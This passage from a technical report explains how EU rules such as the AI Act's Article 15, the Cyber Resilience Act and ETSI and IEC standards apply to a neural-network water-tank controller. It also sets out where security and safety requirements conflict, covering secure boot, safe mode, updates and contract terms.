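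Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible forms of redundancy, and it lists poisoned training data and doctored inputs among the attacks to address. It names no particular hardware. The duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, under an amendment described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

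The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any hardware or software product with a data connection sold in the EU, whether or not it contains AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. The main requirements, including security updates throughout a support period, apply from 11 December 2027. Some products, including processors with security functions and tamper-resistant chips, face stricter assessment. A high-risk AI system that meets this act's security requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but not the parts on accuracy and robustness.

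### The documents applied to the tank

The table shows which rules a plant in the EU could apply to each part of its controller. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. It treats the sensor, the logic and the valve as one safety function, so it covers every part the supervisor depends on.

| Part | Security rules | Safety rules | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Cyber Resilience Act, if it has a data connection | IEC 61508, if the supervisor uses it | A false reading that changes slowly enough to look real |
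| Neural network | ETSI's platform requirements, and Article 15 if the system is high-risk | TR 5469 | Bad training and backdoors |
| Accelerator | ETSI's platform requirements, Cyber Resilience Act | IEC 61508, if the supervisor runs on it | Wrong arithmetic that raises no alarm |
| Supervisor | Cyber Resilience Act, and secure boot if it shares the platform | IEC 61508, TR 5469 | An intruder who changes the threshold |

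The first difficulty is deciding whether ETSI's requirements apply. TS 104 033 covers data centres and edge computing, but makers of embedded devices may adapt it to their resources. The vendor of the tank's controller could call it either an edge platform or an embedded device, and calling it an embedded device would make even secure boot, which the standard otherwise requires, optional.

The network's legal category is also unclear. AI that serves as a safety component in a water supply counts as high-risk, but a vendor with a good conventional supervisor could argue that the supervisor ensures safety and the network only saves energy. If regulators accepted this, Article 15 would not apply to the network. That would be reasonable if the supervisor is independent of the network, but risky if the two share a sensor.

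The standards cover the sensor least well. The platform requirements apply to a reading only once it reaches the computer. A safety standard accounts for how often sensors break, but it doesn't give the probability that an intruder will falsify two of them at the same time. The plant has to analyse that risk itself or rely on the float switch.

Security and safety rules can also conflict. When secure boot detects that the supervisor's program has changed, it blocks the program from starting. This is correct for security, but it leaves the tank without a supervisor, which is a safety problem. The valve must therefore close by itself when the signal stops, for example with a spring, and someone on call must be able to respond before the tank runs dry.

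The word "safe" causes similar trouble. ETSI's safe mode restores the computer and doesn't mention the machine the computer controls. If the recovery takes 10 minutes, the level is 8.5 m and the valve stays fully open, the water reaches

8.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 10.5 m

The device must either command the valve to close before entering safe mode or leave the valve to a separate supervisor. Slowing a hot accelerator is harmless when the network produces a decision once a minute, but a late command could be dangerous on Phan and colleagues' rover, which needs a new decision about 10 times a second.

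Security and safety conflict most often over updates. Security staff want to install a fix within days, but safety engineers have to assess each change and repeat the affected tests, which can take weeks. If the supervisor runs on its own processor, the plant can quickly update the device that runs the network and the driver without touching the program on which its safety proof depends. If they all run on the same chip, engineers have to check again after every driver update that the supervisor still runs on time.

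Until the standards fit together better, the plant can settle much of this in its purchase contract. For example, it could make ETSI's integrity check mandatory and require the vendor to show that the valve closes when secure boot fails. ETSI requires manufacturers to disable the debug port, but the plant's engineers may want to use it to find faults, so the contract should provide another way to read the device's fault log that doesn't allow anyone to change a weight or the threshold.
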